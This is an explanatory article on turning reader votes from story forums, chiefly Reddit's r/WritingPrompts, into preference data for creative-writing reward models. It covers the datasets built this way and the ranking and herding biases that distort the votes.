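# Online Community Votes as Preference Data for Creative Writing Reward Models

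## How a reader's vote becomes a training label

A reward model is a program that reads a text and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would prefer that text. Developers use these numbers to rank a language model's outputs or to train the language model. A reward model learns to score texts from examples of human preference. Many such examples already exist online for fiction, because readers of story forums and fan-fiction archives leave millions of upvotes, follows and other marks of approval. Researchers turn these marks into preference pairs (two stories, usually written for the same prompt, with one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected") and train reward models on them.

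### Why fiction has no answer key

A computer can often mark answers in mathematics and programming. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for stories, credits much of the recent progress in those two fields to training against rule-based checkers, which mark each output correct or incorrect. Stories have no comparable test of correctness. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of story pairs from Reddit, points out that two writers can answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories.

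Older automatic measures count the words and phrases a new text shares with a reference text. This works reasonably well for translation, where two good versions of a sentence resemble each other, but two good stories on the same subject may share hardly any phrases. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) rejected such measures for open-ended stories.

Programs can check stories, but only by measuring proxies. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, had a language model write such programs to predict story votes. One of the most useful was meant to check the shape of the plot. It measures how the text breaks into paragraphs and whether verbs grow denser as the story goes on. Verb density provides very little evidence about a plot. Their counterpart for software provides firmer evidence about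 code, because it checks whether tests that used to fail now pass.

Collecting people's preferences properly takes a lot of work. For one set of writing preferences described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators had eight hours of calibration on the scoring guide before producing any usable labels, a total of 88 working hours if each attended all of it. They then scored every text from 0 to 3 on creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark uses 263 pairs from that set, with a median text length of about 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For comparison, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the reward-model data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, at 33,000 prompts.

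Votes are free and plentiful. Spangher and colleagues collected 96,080 stories from one Reddit forum, with at least 5.7 million votes between them, or about sixty per story. They call these judgments "found", as opposed to the "elicited" judgments of paid raters. They see an advantage in found judgments beyond price, because people who know their choices are being observed tend to fall back on reasons they can put into words, while a reader who upvotes a story doesn't have to explain the vote to anyone.

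Researchers who use existing votes have no control over who read which story, in what order, or why they clicked. Fein and colleagues, who built their dataset on upvotes, acknowledge that they don't know what else an upvote may reflect. They cite research finding that people vote partly out of altruism and a wish to stand out as individuals, and they note that Reddit's users reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged.

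### Where the votes come from

Most of the research uses r/WritingPrompts, a section of the discussion site Reddit. Fein and colleagues report that it has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. One user posts a prompt, typically a premise of a sentence or two, and others reply with stories in the comments. Direct replies to the prompt must be stories or poems, and stories must be at least 100 words long. An automatic message in each thread provides a place for all other discussion. Writers need not follow every detail of the prompt. Short tags before the title mark the kind of prompt. *STORYTELLER* (2025) lists eleven, including "WP" for an ordinary prompt, "SP" for one of at most 100 characters and "IP" for an image.

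Each reader can then give a comment one vote, up or down, and the comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, a guide to the site, 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes give a score of 8. According to the guide, the comments with the highest scores appear first by default, but readers can choose another order. One alternative, called "best", which Reddit introduced in 2009, ranks comments by a cautious estimate of the share of voters who approve rather than by score.

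Sorting comments by score affects the scores they go on to receive. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that readers see the early comments first, that those comments have the longest time to gather votes, and that a good late one may sit near the bottom because few people scroll that far. Writers know this, and one of them, in *Interest in a weekly or biweekly writing prompt?*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, remembers racing through stories to post first and giving up on others that had taken too long, because they would only get lost.

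Two other sites come up often. Archive of Our Own is a non-profit archive of fan fiction, which borrows characters and settings from existing books, films and games. Readers can leave kudos, a one-click mark of approval, and the site shows how many times people have opened each work.

Royal Road carries serial fiction that authors post for free. Much of it is LitRPG, a kind of fantasy in which characters gain levels as in a video game. Publishers Weekly's *LitRPG Goes Mainstream* (2024) reports that many authors in the genre found their readers on platforms like it. Readers can follow a serial to keep up with new chapters, and Spangher and colleagues use the follower count the way they use upvotes on Reddit.

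### From votes to scores

A thread with three stories yields three possible pairs, and in each pair the story with the higher score becomes "chosen". Ten stories would yield 45 pairs, but most threads are small. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports an average of 2.8 stories per prompt in the corpus that Fan and colleagues collected. Pairing stories within a thread removes one source of unfairness, the popularity of the prompt. A mediocre story under a popular prompt can easily outscore a good one under a prompt that few people opened.

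Each training pair records which of two stories got more votes, but not how many more. A pair of stories with 5,000 and 12 votes gets the same "chosen, rejected" label as a pair with 15 and 12.

To learn from such labels, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of the combined strength:

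$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number. Writing $p = e^{r}$ solves this, and after dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Add 5 to both and the probability stays where it was.

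The network itself is usually an ordinary language model with one small layer added at the end. It reads the prompt and a story, and the added layer converts its internal state at the last token into a single score $r$. During training it scores both stories of a pair, and the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the observed choice a low probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

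Suppose the model gives the chosen story a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. The model already scores the chosen story higher, and training will move the two scores slightly further apart. Now suppose the votes had gone the other way, so that the story scored 0.4 is labelled "chosen". The model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.31, so the loss rises to about 1.17. Training also adjusts the scores more strongly, because the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability of the labelled outcome, which is 0.69 in this case and 0.31 in the first.

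That asymmetry lets the model correct its mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label here moves the scores more than twice as much as a right one would. Over many similar pairs, the updates balance out at a score difference of 0.8 if the first kind of story wins 69% of the time. Better prose and an earlier posting time produce the same label, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

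The way developers use the reward model makes this more serious. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n stories and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model's own weights change so that it writes higher-scoring texts, usually with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point to prevent over-optimisation. If the reward model gives higher scores to texts with some irrelevant feature, both methods will tend to favour texts with that feature.

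### Two ways to grade a reward model

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen story higher. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences across cultures, writes it for $N$ pairs as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[r_{\text{chosen}}^{(i)} > r_{\text{rejected}}^{(i)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50%.

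Spangher and colleagues report AUC instead of pairwise accuracy. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn positive item (here, a story from the highly voted half) above a randomly drawn negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The two measures can differ on the same scores. Suppose the model scores the chosen and rejected stories at 1.2 and 0.4 under one prompt, and at 0.3 and −0.5 under another. Both pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUC also compares stories across prompts, and the second prompt's chosen story (0.3) scores below the first prompt's rejected story (0.4). Three of the four comparisons are correct, so AUC is 0.75. Training only on pairs within a prompt does not require a model to score different prompts on a common scale. An accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.78 are therefore different results, and comparing them across studies takes some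 care.

### What a vote count measures

Both grades measure agreement with the votes. It is harder to say what the votes measure, because a vote count may reflect at least three things: how many people saw the story, how many of them liked it, and how good a trained reader would find it.

The number who saw it, the story's exposure, works as a multiplier. If 2,000 people read a story and 5% of them upvote it, it gets 100 votes. If 200 people read its neighbour and 20% upvote, the neighbour gets 40. The first story becomes "chosen", although readers of the second were four times as likely to approve. Position on the page matters to exposure: Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, tracked 10,000 posts on Reddit's r/popular feed and found that a higher place brought comments in faster. (Those were posts in a site-wide feed, and replies in a story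 thread may behave somewhat differently.)

A comment downloaded from Reddit typically includes its author, time, text and net score, but not the number of people who saw it, so one can't divide the score by exposure. The split between upvotes and downvotes is also missing, and it can matter a good deal. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), a post on a personal blog, gives the example of a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes. Barely half of its voters approved, but its score of 500 is higher than that of a comment with 400 upvotes and 20 downvotes.

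Even a perfect record of what community voters liked would leave out the judgments of trained readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's judgments to estimate how much weight that reader gave to different features of a text, then used those weights to sort the readers into two groups. General readers were mostly in one group and literary critics and experts mostly in the other, with literature students spread across both. Spangher and colleagues accordingly keep community votes separate from expert selections such as the Wigleaf Top 50, for which a guest editor picks very short stories from a longlist.

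Exposure can bias a reward model even when its input is only the text, without the posting time or the story's position on the page, because posting time is related to the writing. A short comic piece takes less time to write than a slow, sad one, so it goes up earlier, sits higher on the page and collects more votes. The model then learns to give short comic pieces higher scores. If posting time were unrelated to the writing, exposure would mostly add noise to the labels, and more data would partly make up for it.

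Researchers who train story models on votes therefore need to find out what distorts the votes and how much of that distortion they can remove. They also need to measure how closely a model trained on the corrected votes agrees with expert readers, who may want something different from a story than voters do.

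## The story datasets built from upvotes

Researchers have built several quite different datasets from one forum's votes, because there are many ways to decide from votes which of two stories readers preferred. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin had earlier gathered their 2018 corpus of prompts and stories from the same forum to train a program that writes fiction, and later researchers returned for the votes. Another earlier dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, used Reddit votes to label how helpful people found a reply rather than how much they enjoyed a story. Fein and colleagues borrowed from its method when they built LitBench.

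### Pairs from the two extremes

In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) started with 193,842 stories from r/WritingPrompts, all from before March 2020, along with their scores and reader comments. They removed stories from the last few months, since a new story has few upvotes whether it is good or bad, and kept those of 200 to 800 words. They labelled stories with a score of at least 50 "chosen" and those with a score of 0 or less "rejected", and discarded the rest.

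That left 18,093 high-scoring stories and 45,836 low-scoring ones, or 63,929 in all. Each high-scoring story can form a pair with every low-scoring story under its prompt, so the dataset has 116,971 pairs, and the average high-scoring story appears in more than six of them. The pairs therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of pairs with no stories in common. For example, if a high-scoring story that appears in six pairs has a first-person narrator, that feature is on the "chosen" side six times.

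With a gap this wide, a few stray votes can't reverse a label, but exposure can still affect it. A story with a score of 50 had at least 50 voters, while a score of 0 can come from one upvote and one downvote. Some pairs probably compare a widely read story with one that hardly anybody opened.

The StoryER model reads one story at a time and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues trained it with a margin loss instead of the Bradley–Terry loss:

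$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; s_{\text{low}} - s_{\text{high}} + 0.3)$$

Once the model scores the more upvoted story 0.3 above the other, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting training. With a Bradley–Terry loss, every pair keeps pushing its two scores apart, but more weakly as the gap grows.

The trained StoryER model ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. Two existing measures of story quality, UNION and MANPLTS, scored 48.7% and 53.1%, close to guessing. Both test for the kind of incoherence found in machine-written text, which human writers seldom produce. Perplexity, a cruder baseline that measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, scored 61.8% without any training on votes. The predictability of the wording alone therefore gave about half of the StoryER model's advantage over guessing.

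The dataset also contains 45,948 ratings, each with a written comment, on ten aspects of a story such as its opening, its ending, its characters and how funny it is. Crowd-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied 28,099 of them. The other 17,849 began as reader comments on Reddit. One program sorted these comments by aspect and another converted their tone into a rating from 1 to 5. Adding the Reddit ratings raised the average rating across aspects from 2.56 to 3.26, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that few readers comment on a poor story. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on the ratings and comments as well as the pairs, its accuracy on the pairs rose from 71.1% to the 73.9% reported above.

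Chen and colleagues also compared the votes with crd-workers' ratings. Eight crowd-workers rated each of 400 stories, half from each end of the upvote range, and the researchers kept the 200 stories on which the raters agreed most. The highly upvoted stories in that set got higher ratings, which is some evidence that upvotes track preference. But dropping the disputed stories probably made votes and ratings look closer than they are for ordinary stories.

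The model did not work well on other kinds of fiction. Fairy tales averaged 0.23, passages from a large collection of books 0.29 and children's books 0.32, all below the 0.35 average for low-scoring stories from r/WritingPrompts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difference in writing style distorted the scores, and they recommend using the model only to compare stories written for the same prompt.

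### Pairs among stories that did well

LitBench excludes the low-voted stories that StoryER depends on. Fein and colleagues required every story to have at least 10 upvotes, and the chosen story in each pair to lead by at least 25% of its own count. A story with 14 upvotes leads one with 10 by 29%, but a story with 13 leads by only 23%, so every chosen story has at least 14. A four-vote difference can therefore decide a label, and many of the rejected stories do have close to 10 upvotes.

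They also excluded stories under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens, paired stories only when the winner was posted later than the loser, and balanced the lengths of winners and losers.

The training set has 43,827 pairs drawn from 50,309 stories. These stories come from a public collection of r/WritingPrompts stories from before 2023, most of them from 2014 to 2022. For the test set, Fein and colleagues searched Reddit using the posts in Fan, Lewis and Dauphin's corpus, found more than 5,000 prompts, and kept only stories from after 2 January 2023. This produced 2,480 pairs from 3,543 stories averaging 550 words.

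The split by date keeps training stories out of the test set. It was also meant to give a fair test of language models whose own training data ended before the split, but newer models have later cutoffs. Spangher and colleagues put the cutoff for Llama 3.1, one of the models that Fein and colleagues tested, at December 2023, so its training data may include a year's worth of the test stories. Newer models' training data may include most of them. However, a story can appear in training data without its score. Spangher and colleagues looked for an effect of such exposure in five of their own tasks and found none. The advantage of text-trained models over criteria-based ones was no larger on texts that could have been in the base model's training data than on later texts.

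Reddit users keep the copyright in their comments, so the test set is distributed as a list of about 3,500 comment IDs with code for downloading the texts. If an author deletes a story, anyone who downloads the benchmark later can lose every pair that contains it.

### Trained models against general-purpose judges

Fein and colleagues trained two main kinds of reward model on the pairs. Bradley–Terry models score each story separately, while generative reward models read both stories and output the letter A or B. The best model of each kind matched the votes on 78% of the test pairs.

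For comparison, ten general-purpose language models picked the better story in each pair without training on the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73.1%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 71.0% and GPT-4.1 at 70.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 70.0%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is a little under two points, so the trained models' lead is solid, but the order of the judges around 70% could easily change in another sample. Training matters more than size here. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 58.1% as an untrained judge, while a Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training.

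Some of the judges may have been predicting which story was more popular rather than assessing which was better. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts and, for each family of models, used the one that worked best on 500 pairs from the training data. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A judge given one of those prompts might have chosen differently if asked which story was better.

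Reasoning before the verdict made the trained models worse. A third variant learned to write an explanation first by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, and the paper reports its accuracy as 72% in one place and 74% in another. Fein and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. Learning from GPT-4.1 may also have lowered accuracy, since GPT-4.1 itself agreed with the votes on only 70% of the test pairs. The reasoning variant improved steadily with model size while the plain generative one did not, so a larger model might close the gap.

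In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how developers train such models. With only two possible verdicts, a model can write a poor critique and still pick the right text. If training rewards only the verdict, it reinforces the poor critique too. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for the critique, derived from 12,000 examples with human critiques. Another 48,000 examples, some from LitBench, had only a verdict. Their method beat the baselines on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench. The baselines were also generative models, so the experiment supports training on better critiques but doesn't show whether a model that skips the critique would do better still.

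Fein and colleagues published LitBench at the EACL conference in March 2026 with the same dataset sizes and main results, 73% and 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so its 73% is a poor guide to how well the strongest current models would do.

### One label per story

Spangher and colleagues labeled stories individually instead of in pairs. Their collection, CreativePreferences, covers seven fields, and its r/WritingPrompts task labels a story high if its score is at least 10 and low otherwise. They started from an archive of about 993,000 stories, aimed for 50,000 with each label, balanced the two groups for length, and ended with 48,040 in each.

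Cleaning the data revealed two problems. In an earlier version of the dataset, 42.6% of the 87,000 stories were near-duplicates. A fragment of a web link, "reddit com r", also appeared 10,834 times in the low-scoring texts but only 2,126 times in the high-scoring ones. Much of the difference came from a standard notice that moderators post when they remove a submission. A model could have raised its accuracy by recognising this notice, without learning anything about fiction. The researchers deleted 1,957 texts containing the notice, all from the low-scoring group, where they made up about 4% of the texts.

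Edit markers are a subtler leak that remains in the data. Authors edit successful stories more often, so 1,439 of the high-scoring texts contain an edit marker, compared with 866 of the low-scoring ones. Because the votes led to these edits, a model that uses the marker is using a result of the vote. The dataset also doesn't record who wrote each story, so researchers can't use it to check whether well-known authors get votes because of their names.

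Prompts matter here in a different way than in LitBench. Only 42.1% of the stories share a prompt with another story in the set, and Spangher and colleagues used the prompts to divide the data, not to form pairs. All stories for one prompt go either into training or into testing. Otherwise a model could memorise which prompts had drawn high scores and recognise them in the test. Where a prompt has several stories, they estimate that knowing the prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about a story's label. (The true figure is probably lower. Two stories under one prompt have matching labels half the time by pure chance, and a simple estimate counts every match as information.)

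Dividing the data this way stops the memorising, but unlike pairing stories within a prompt, it doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's popularity from the labels. The model's input includes the prompt as well as the story, so it can still learn which kinds of prompt attract many readers and apply that to new prompts.

The text-trained model reached an AUC of 0.79 on 7,008 stories it had not trained on. The AUC fell by 0.05 after Spangher and colleagues adjusted for 70 features they considered spurious, and they project that further adjustment would lower it to about 0.73.

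### Votes as one ingredient among others

Votes can also play a very small part in a story preference dataset. *StoryAlign* describes a training set of roughly 100,000 pairs (93,729 by the paper's own statistics), and readers' behaviour decided only about 6,000 of them. In about 30,000 pairs, the chosen story is a human original and the rejected one is a language model's rewrite, usually a worse version. Another 10,000 or so pair two machine-written stories, and the chosen one comes from the model that had the human author's text as a guide. In most of the rest, language models wrote both stories, and the label came either from another model's judgment or from the assumption that a larger model writes better.

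The 6,000 pairs come from the Chinese site Douban. The stories there don't answer shared prompts, so the developers paired stories from the same genre or the same author's column and had GPT-4o invent a premise that could have led to both. They labelled the story with the higher count "chosen". This count is "upvotes" in the paper's introduction but "readership count" in its method section. Readership is more likely correct, since the method section gives the actual labelling procedure. If so, the labels record how many people read a story, whether or not they liked it, and exposure affects them even more directly than it affects votes.

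It is doubtful that the Douban pairs helped. The developers replaced them with the same number of machine-made pairs and reported that average accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 75.0% to 73.9%. But the five category scores they list for the model trained on the replacements average 75.0%, with or without weighting by category size. If those scores are correct, the replacement made no difference to average accuracy. Accuracy on creativity fell by about eight points, while accuracy on characterisation rose by seven.

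Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained on forum votes alone. They took two random replies to the same post and labelled the one with more net votes as chosen. To compare sources, they trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The copy trained on StackExchange, a question-and-answer network, correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Reddit beat Quora on some other benchmarks, but StackExchange did best throughout, so Wang and colleagues used it for the main experiment, with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

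More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. Neither more votes nor larger models consistently improved results on subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the tests. Their models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of the people and AI systems that produced the subjective labels preferred longer or richer answers.

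These tests concern chatbot answers, and a StackExchange vote often rewards a correct solution, so the result may not transfer to fiction. But it is evidence against the idea that a model will learn taste if given enough votes. Votes were more useful as a first stage of training. When Wang and colleagues then trained the model on preferences collected from human raters, it did better on many tests than a model trained without the votes, and it gained most where rater preferences were few. The same approach looks worth trying for fiction, where votes are plentiful but expert judgments are scarce.

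### Why the accuracies do not line up

The three datasets treat an r/WritingPrompts story with 12 upvotes differently. StoryER excludes it, because it leaves out stories with between 0 and 50 upvotes. LitBench can include it only as the rejected story in a pair, since every preferred story has at least 14. CreativePreferences counts it as a success.

| Dataset | What earns the better label | What it is compared with | Size | Published result |
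|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryER (Chen and colleagues) | A score of at least 50 | A story for the same prompt with 0 or less | 116,971 pairs | 73.9% pairwise accuracy |
| LitBench (Fein and colleagues) | A lead of at least 25% | A story for the same prompt with at least 10 upvotes | 43,827 training and 2,480 test pairs | 78% pairwise accuracy |
| CreativePreferences, r/WritingPrompts task (Spangher and colleagues) | A score of at least 10 | Stories below 10, under any prompt | 96,080 stories | AUC of 0.79, or 0.74 after adjustment |
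| Douban pairs (*StoryAlign*) | More readers | A story in the same genre or author's column | About 6,000 pairs | No clear effect on overall accuracy |
| WorldPM (Wang and colleagues) | More net votes | A reply to the same post | 15 million pairs | No steady gain on subjective preferences |

A model trained on StoryER therefore learns to distinguish popular stories from those that readers ignored or voted down, while a model trained on LitBench learns to rank stories that all did well. The LitBench model is extrapolating when it scores very bad prose, because its training data has no such examples.

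The choice of pairs also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes exactly and a reward model has learned every story's true score. On pairs whose scores differ by 3, the stronger story wins the vote with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$, so the reward model's expected accuracy is about 95%. On pairs whose scores differ by 0.4, it falls to about 60%. Each real thread runs only once, so nobody can see how often a 14-to-10 result would have been reversed, and the maximum achievable accuracy on LitBench is unknown.

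By this reasoning, StoryER's pairs should be easier than LitBench's, but the published accuracy on them is lower, at 73.9% compared with 78%. The difference in models probably explains much of this. Chen and colleagues built theirs on Longformer, a 2020 design, while Fein and colleagues started from a much newer Llama model. LitBench's rules on posting time and length also change which clues a model can use. The two accuracies therefore don't show which dataset has the better labels.

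The remaining results are on different scales. The AUC for CreativePreferences includes comparisons between stories for different prompts. In StoryAlign's benchmark, a model picks the best of four stories, so guessing is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a test of pairs. To separate the difficulty of a test from the strength of a model, researchers would have to run the same model on each test and report its accuracy separately for narrow and wide gaps in votes.

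## Experiments on early votes, page position and voting without reading

A lead of four votes can decide which of two stories LitBench labels "chosen". Such a lead may have little to do with the stories themselves, because votes attract more votes. One reason is herding. Readers see a comment's score before they vote, and a high score can make them more likely to upvote it. The other reason is position bias. People pay more attention to items near the top of a page, whatever their quality, and a site that sorts by votes puts popular items there.

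Vote records alone can't show how strong these effects are, because a good story would also get votes early and keep getting them. To measure the effects, researchers have cast votes at random, hidden vote counts from some readers and shuffled the order of lists.

### Random votes on Reddit

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment on Reddit. From September 2013 to the end of January 2014, a program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. It waited a random time of up to an hour before voting. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Because the program assigned the treatments at random, a consistent difference between the groups has to come from that single vote.

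Across 93,019 posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) had already reported in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* that the median post ended with a score of 2, with or without an extra upvote. The upvote mattered more for the few high-scoring posts, and it made a final score of 2,000 or more 24.6% more likely.

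A story on r/WritingPrompts is a comment under a post, so the parallel experiment on comments is more relevant. The program took the newest comment under the top post on Reddit's "rising" list and treated it the same way. One downvote cut a comment's final score by 37.4% on average, while one upvote had no reliable effect on the average score.

The comment experiment has some problems. The paper gives its size as 128,316 comments in one place and 96,486 in another. The larger figure is exactly the smaller one plus the 31,830 downvoted comments, so it probably counts that group twice. (At one comment every two minutes, five months would not have been long enough to reach 128,316 anyway.)

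The sizes of the comment groups are more worrying. With equal probabilities, each group should have had about 32,200 comments, give or take a few hundred. Instead, 35,704 comments were upvoted, 31,830 were downvoted and 28,952 were left alone, whereas the groups in the post experiment are as even as expected. Either the program did not assign comments with equal probability or some comments dropped out of the data. If comments did drop out and their scores were unusual, some of the measured effect may come from their absence.

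The scores are also extremely skewed. Most comments get no votes and a few get thousands, so a handful of comments can change a group's average. As a result, different statistical tests give different answers. When Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1% of comments, the upvoted group's average was not significantly higher than the untouched group's. Two tests that compare whole distributions instead of averages did show a significant difference. So did a test on the logarithms of the scores, but it had to leave out every comment with a score of zero or less. For one test, the paper reports that both the upvoted and the downvoted comments scored higher than the untouched ones. An extra upvote probably helps ordinary comments a little, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it adds on average.

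An upvote on a comment had a clear effect when the program voted within minutes, but almost no effect when it waited an hour. For posts, the delay made little difference.

Glenski and Weninger have a plausible explanation for the large effect of downvotes. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread a single downvote could push a new comment out of view. This rarely happens to stories, because most prompts get only a few stories. A downvoted story drops below the others but usually stays on the page, so 37.4% is probably too high for a typical story thread.

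### A site where readers corrected the downvotes

An earlier experiment found almost the reverse. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) manipulated votes on comments at an unnamed news site. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. The artificial upvotes did not lead readers to cast extra downvotes, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *Meta*.

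Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on the average rating. Taylor (2013) explains in a summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some readers followed a negative rating while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The order of the comments probably accounts for much of the contrast with Reddit. The news site listed comments by time, so a vote changed a comment's score but not its position. Readers who thought a downvote unfair could still find the comment and upvote it. On Reddit a downvote also moves the comment down, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the sites differed in other ways. The news site let users mark friends and enemies, and the sociologist Duncan Watts, commenting for MIT News, credited friends with correcting the downvotes. Reddit users mostly deal with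 strangers. When Glenski and Weninger looked for pairs who regularly replied to each other, they found that more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the commenter had never replied to before.

The 25% effect on the news site is the cleaner measure of herding because position stayed fixed there. Glenski and Weninger's 11% effect for posts mixes herding with position bias, and they think most of it comes from greater visibility.

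Herding could work by attracting different voters or by changing the same voters' opinions. Muchnik and colleagues could follow users over time, and Taylor reports little sign that the artificial votes attracted a friendlier crowd. They found that the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect is a change of opinion. A vote affected in this way is still sincere, so no filter for careless or fake voting would catch it.

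Votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while votes on comments about economics, IT, general news and "fun" did not. Fiction has something in common with both "culture and society" and "fun", so it is unclear from these results whether votes on fiction would show herding.

How much effects of this size distort training labels depends on the labelling rule. Under LitBench's 25% rule, a distortion produces a wrong label only if it removes at least a quarter of the better-liked story's votes or adds at least a third to its rival's. The 37.4% cut from an early downvote is large enough. Suppose two stories would have finished with 20 and 18 votes, too close for LitBench to use. An early downvote reduces the 20 to about 12.5, which is 30% below 18, so the pair enters the dataset with the wrong winner. The average effects of an upvote, 11% on Reddit posts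 and 25% on the news site, are too small to reverse a label on their own. CreativePreferences has no such margin, so losing one vote is enough to relabel a story that would have finished exactly on its threshold of 10.

### Eight audiences, eight sets of hits

Average effects can hide large swings in how individual works fare. To see those swings, researchers need to release the same works to several separate audiences. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it.

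Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their choices were independent of each other, so a song's share of their downloads is a reasonable measure of how much this audience liked it. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", and each participant saw only the counts from their own world. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

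To measure how much luck was involved, the researchers compared each song's market share across worlds. If $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share of the downloads in world $j$, and there are $W$ worlds, the song's unpredictability is its average difference in share over all pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \left| m_{i,j} - m_{i,k} \right|$$

A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 4% in another contributes a difference of 6 points for that pair. Some difference would appear even if participants had not influenced each other, so the researchers also split the independent participants into random halves and calculated the same figure for them. The worlds with visible counts differed from each other significantly more than these halves did. Downloads were also more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among the independent participants.

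The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, participants who could see download counts were shown a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much as Reddit readers are. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second version.

The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs of middling quality could finish almost anywhere. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts's example of a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another.

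A Reddit thread is like one of the eight worlds in the song experiment, except that we can't see how the same stories would have done in the other seven. If stories behave like songs, a very wide gap in votes is decent evidence about which story readers would prefer on their own, and a moderate gap is much weaker evidence. Visible counts and sorting widen the gaps, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much better one story is. Pairwise labels help here because they ignore the size.

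### Position matters more than the number on display

The second music experiment changed two things at once by showing participants download counts and sorting the songs by those counts. Separating the two effects matters for anyone working with old votes, because hiding a site's scores would help little if page order caused most of the bias.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested the effect of story order alone. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a list of science news stories, each with a title and a summary but no vote count, and asked them to recommend the interesting ones. Some workers saw the stories in a random order, and others saw them in a fixed order, in the reverse of that order, with the most recommended at the top, or with the most recently recommended at the top.

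A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The stories' appeal varied by a factor of about four, as measured by the share of workers who voted for each one when the order was random.

Sorting by popularity gave especially erratic results. The order hardly changed after the first 50 or so workers, and the stories at the top kept collecting votes. Lerman and Hogg ran this condition twice with separate groups. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, votes in the two runs had no statistically detectable relationship. The less appealing stories got similarly low totals both times. Putting the most recently recommended story at the top worked better, because any story that got a vote moved up to where readers were more likely to see it. Sorting by popularity can therefore produce arbitrary winners among good stories even when nobody sees a score.

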